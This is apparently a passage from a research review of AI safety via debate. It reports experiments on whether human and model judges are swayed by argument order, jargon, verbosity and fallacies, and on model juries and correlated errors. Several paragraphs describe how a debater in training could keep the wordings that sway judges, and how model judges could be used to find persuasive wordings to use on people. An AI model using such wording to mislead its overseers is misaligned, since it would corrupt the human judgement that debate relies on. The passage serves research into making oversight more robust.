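Recchia and colleagues included a very short debate in a preliminary study with 192 people, who could all question a model before answering. A randomly chosen half also read one argument for each answer. Accuracy was 73 percent with the arguments, 69 percent without them, and 75 percent for the model alone. Longer debates, in which each side can respond to the other, may work better.

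Prior beliefs also mattered in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an experiment on COVID-19 claims with people who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Both groups were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate also raised mainstream judges' confidence in wrong answers less than consultancy did. But debaters usually can't change a judge's prior beliefs, while they can choose their wording.

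### The closest test of wording

There seems to be no published experiment that gives human judges the same AI debate in two equivalent wordings. The closest is by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about four detective stories with known culprits, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote the arguments of one side in one of four ways:

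- The anchoring version changed where information appeared in the argument.
- The verbose version was longer and included an extra supporting reason.
- The fallacy version used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- The jargon version used technical or legal-sounding language.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. The side that spoke first won 67 percent of verdicts when its arguments were rewritten and 50 percent when its opponent's were. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is half the gap between the two conditions. The full gap of 17 points, a *d* of roughly 0.4, is the better comparison with the framing effects in earlier sections.

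This experiment doesn't measure equivalence framing, because an extra reason or a fallacy changes the argument, and judges should respond to some such changes. The jargon version comes closest to equivalence framing because it kept the planned arguments and evidence and changed only the style. Its estimated effect was 7.2 points, with a confidence interval from about −4 to 18. None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own, and the experiment was too small to show whether they differed.

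The average is probably also higher than it would be for typical rewritings. Liu and colleagues first showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated another version. This makes the result a less useful estimate of how much wording sways judges by accident. But a debater in training also keeps the wordings that work, so the selection process is a fair imitation of that risk. The result also suggests that someone could use cheap model judges to find persuasive wordings and then use those wordings on people.

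Two comparisons in the experiment hint at what might protect judges from the manipulated style. The 88 people who correctly said which side had that style chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. However, they answered that question after giving their verdict, so some may have just named the side they had rejected. People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Neither comparison shows that warnings or instructions would help, because the researchers did not assign people to notice the style or to focus on evidence.

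Speaking first seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may just have been easier to solve.

A direct test of framing could use the same kind of debate with fewer changes. Researchers would write two complete descriptions of one decisive fact, such as how often a witness had correctly or incorrectly identified people in the past, and give each judge one of them. In a third group, the opponent would restate the fact in the other wording. Since the stories have known culprits, the experiment could show whether a frame helps a false accusation as much as a true one. It should include many stories, because when people judged whether statistics were true or false in earlier experiments,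 the better wording varied by statement.

### Models in place of judges

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so most training would rely on models that imitate people. Several recent experiments are relevant to whether such models would be more consistent than the people they replace, though none compares equivalent wordings.

Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* reports on an experiment in which 20 AI systems judged legal cases. Stronger AI advocates won between 58 and 71 percent of cases on average. The researchers describe what appears to be the same experiment in the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* and say they assigned the advocates to sides at random. A preference for one advocate therefore had to come from the form or content of the arguments. The design doesn't separate the two, and a good judge should be persuaded by better content. A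 test of framing would keep the content fixed and change only the form.

A panel of models may also be less independent than a panel of people. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes. In the worked example, the 101 judges' random errors were independent. If models' random errors are correlated, adding more models reduces the noise less, and it still doesn't reduce the framing effect.

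Similarly, Carro and colleagues found that increasing their panels from three to seven models did not significantly improve accuracy under any of the voting or discussion methods. Discussion did improve accuracy among seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas, but not among seven copies of one model. Different models might also respond differently to wording, in which case a mixed panel would reduce framing effects. Developers could test this by giving each model both wordings in separate sessions, which costs far less than recruiting people.

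Debate itself had mixed effects on the model judges. Accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72 to 48 percent for the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. Most of the other models showed no significant change. A model that gives the same verdict for both wordings could therefore still be a poor judge, so developers would have to test its accuracy separately.
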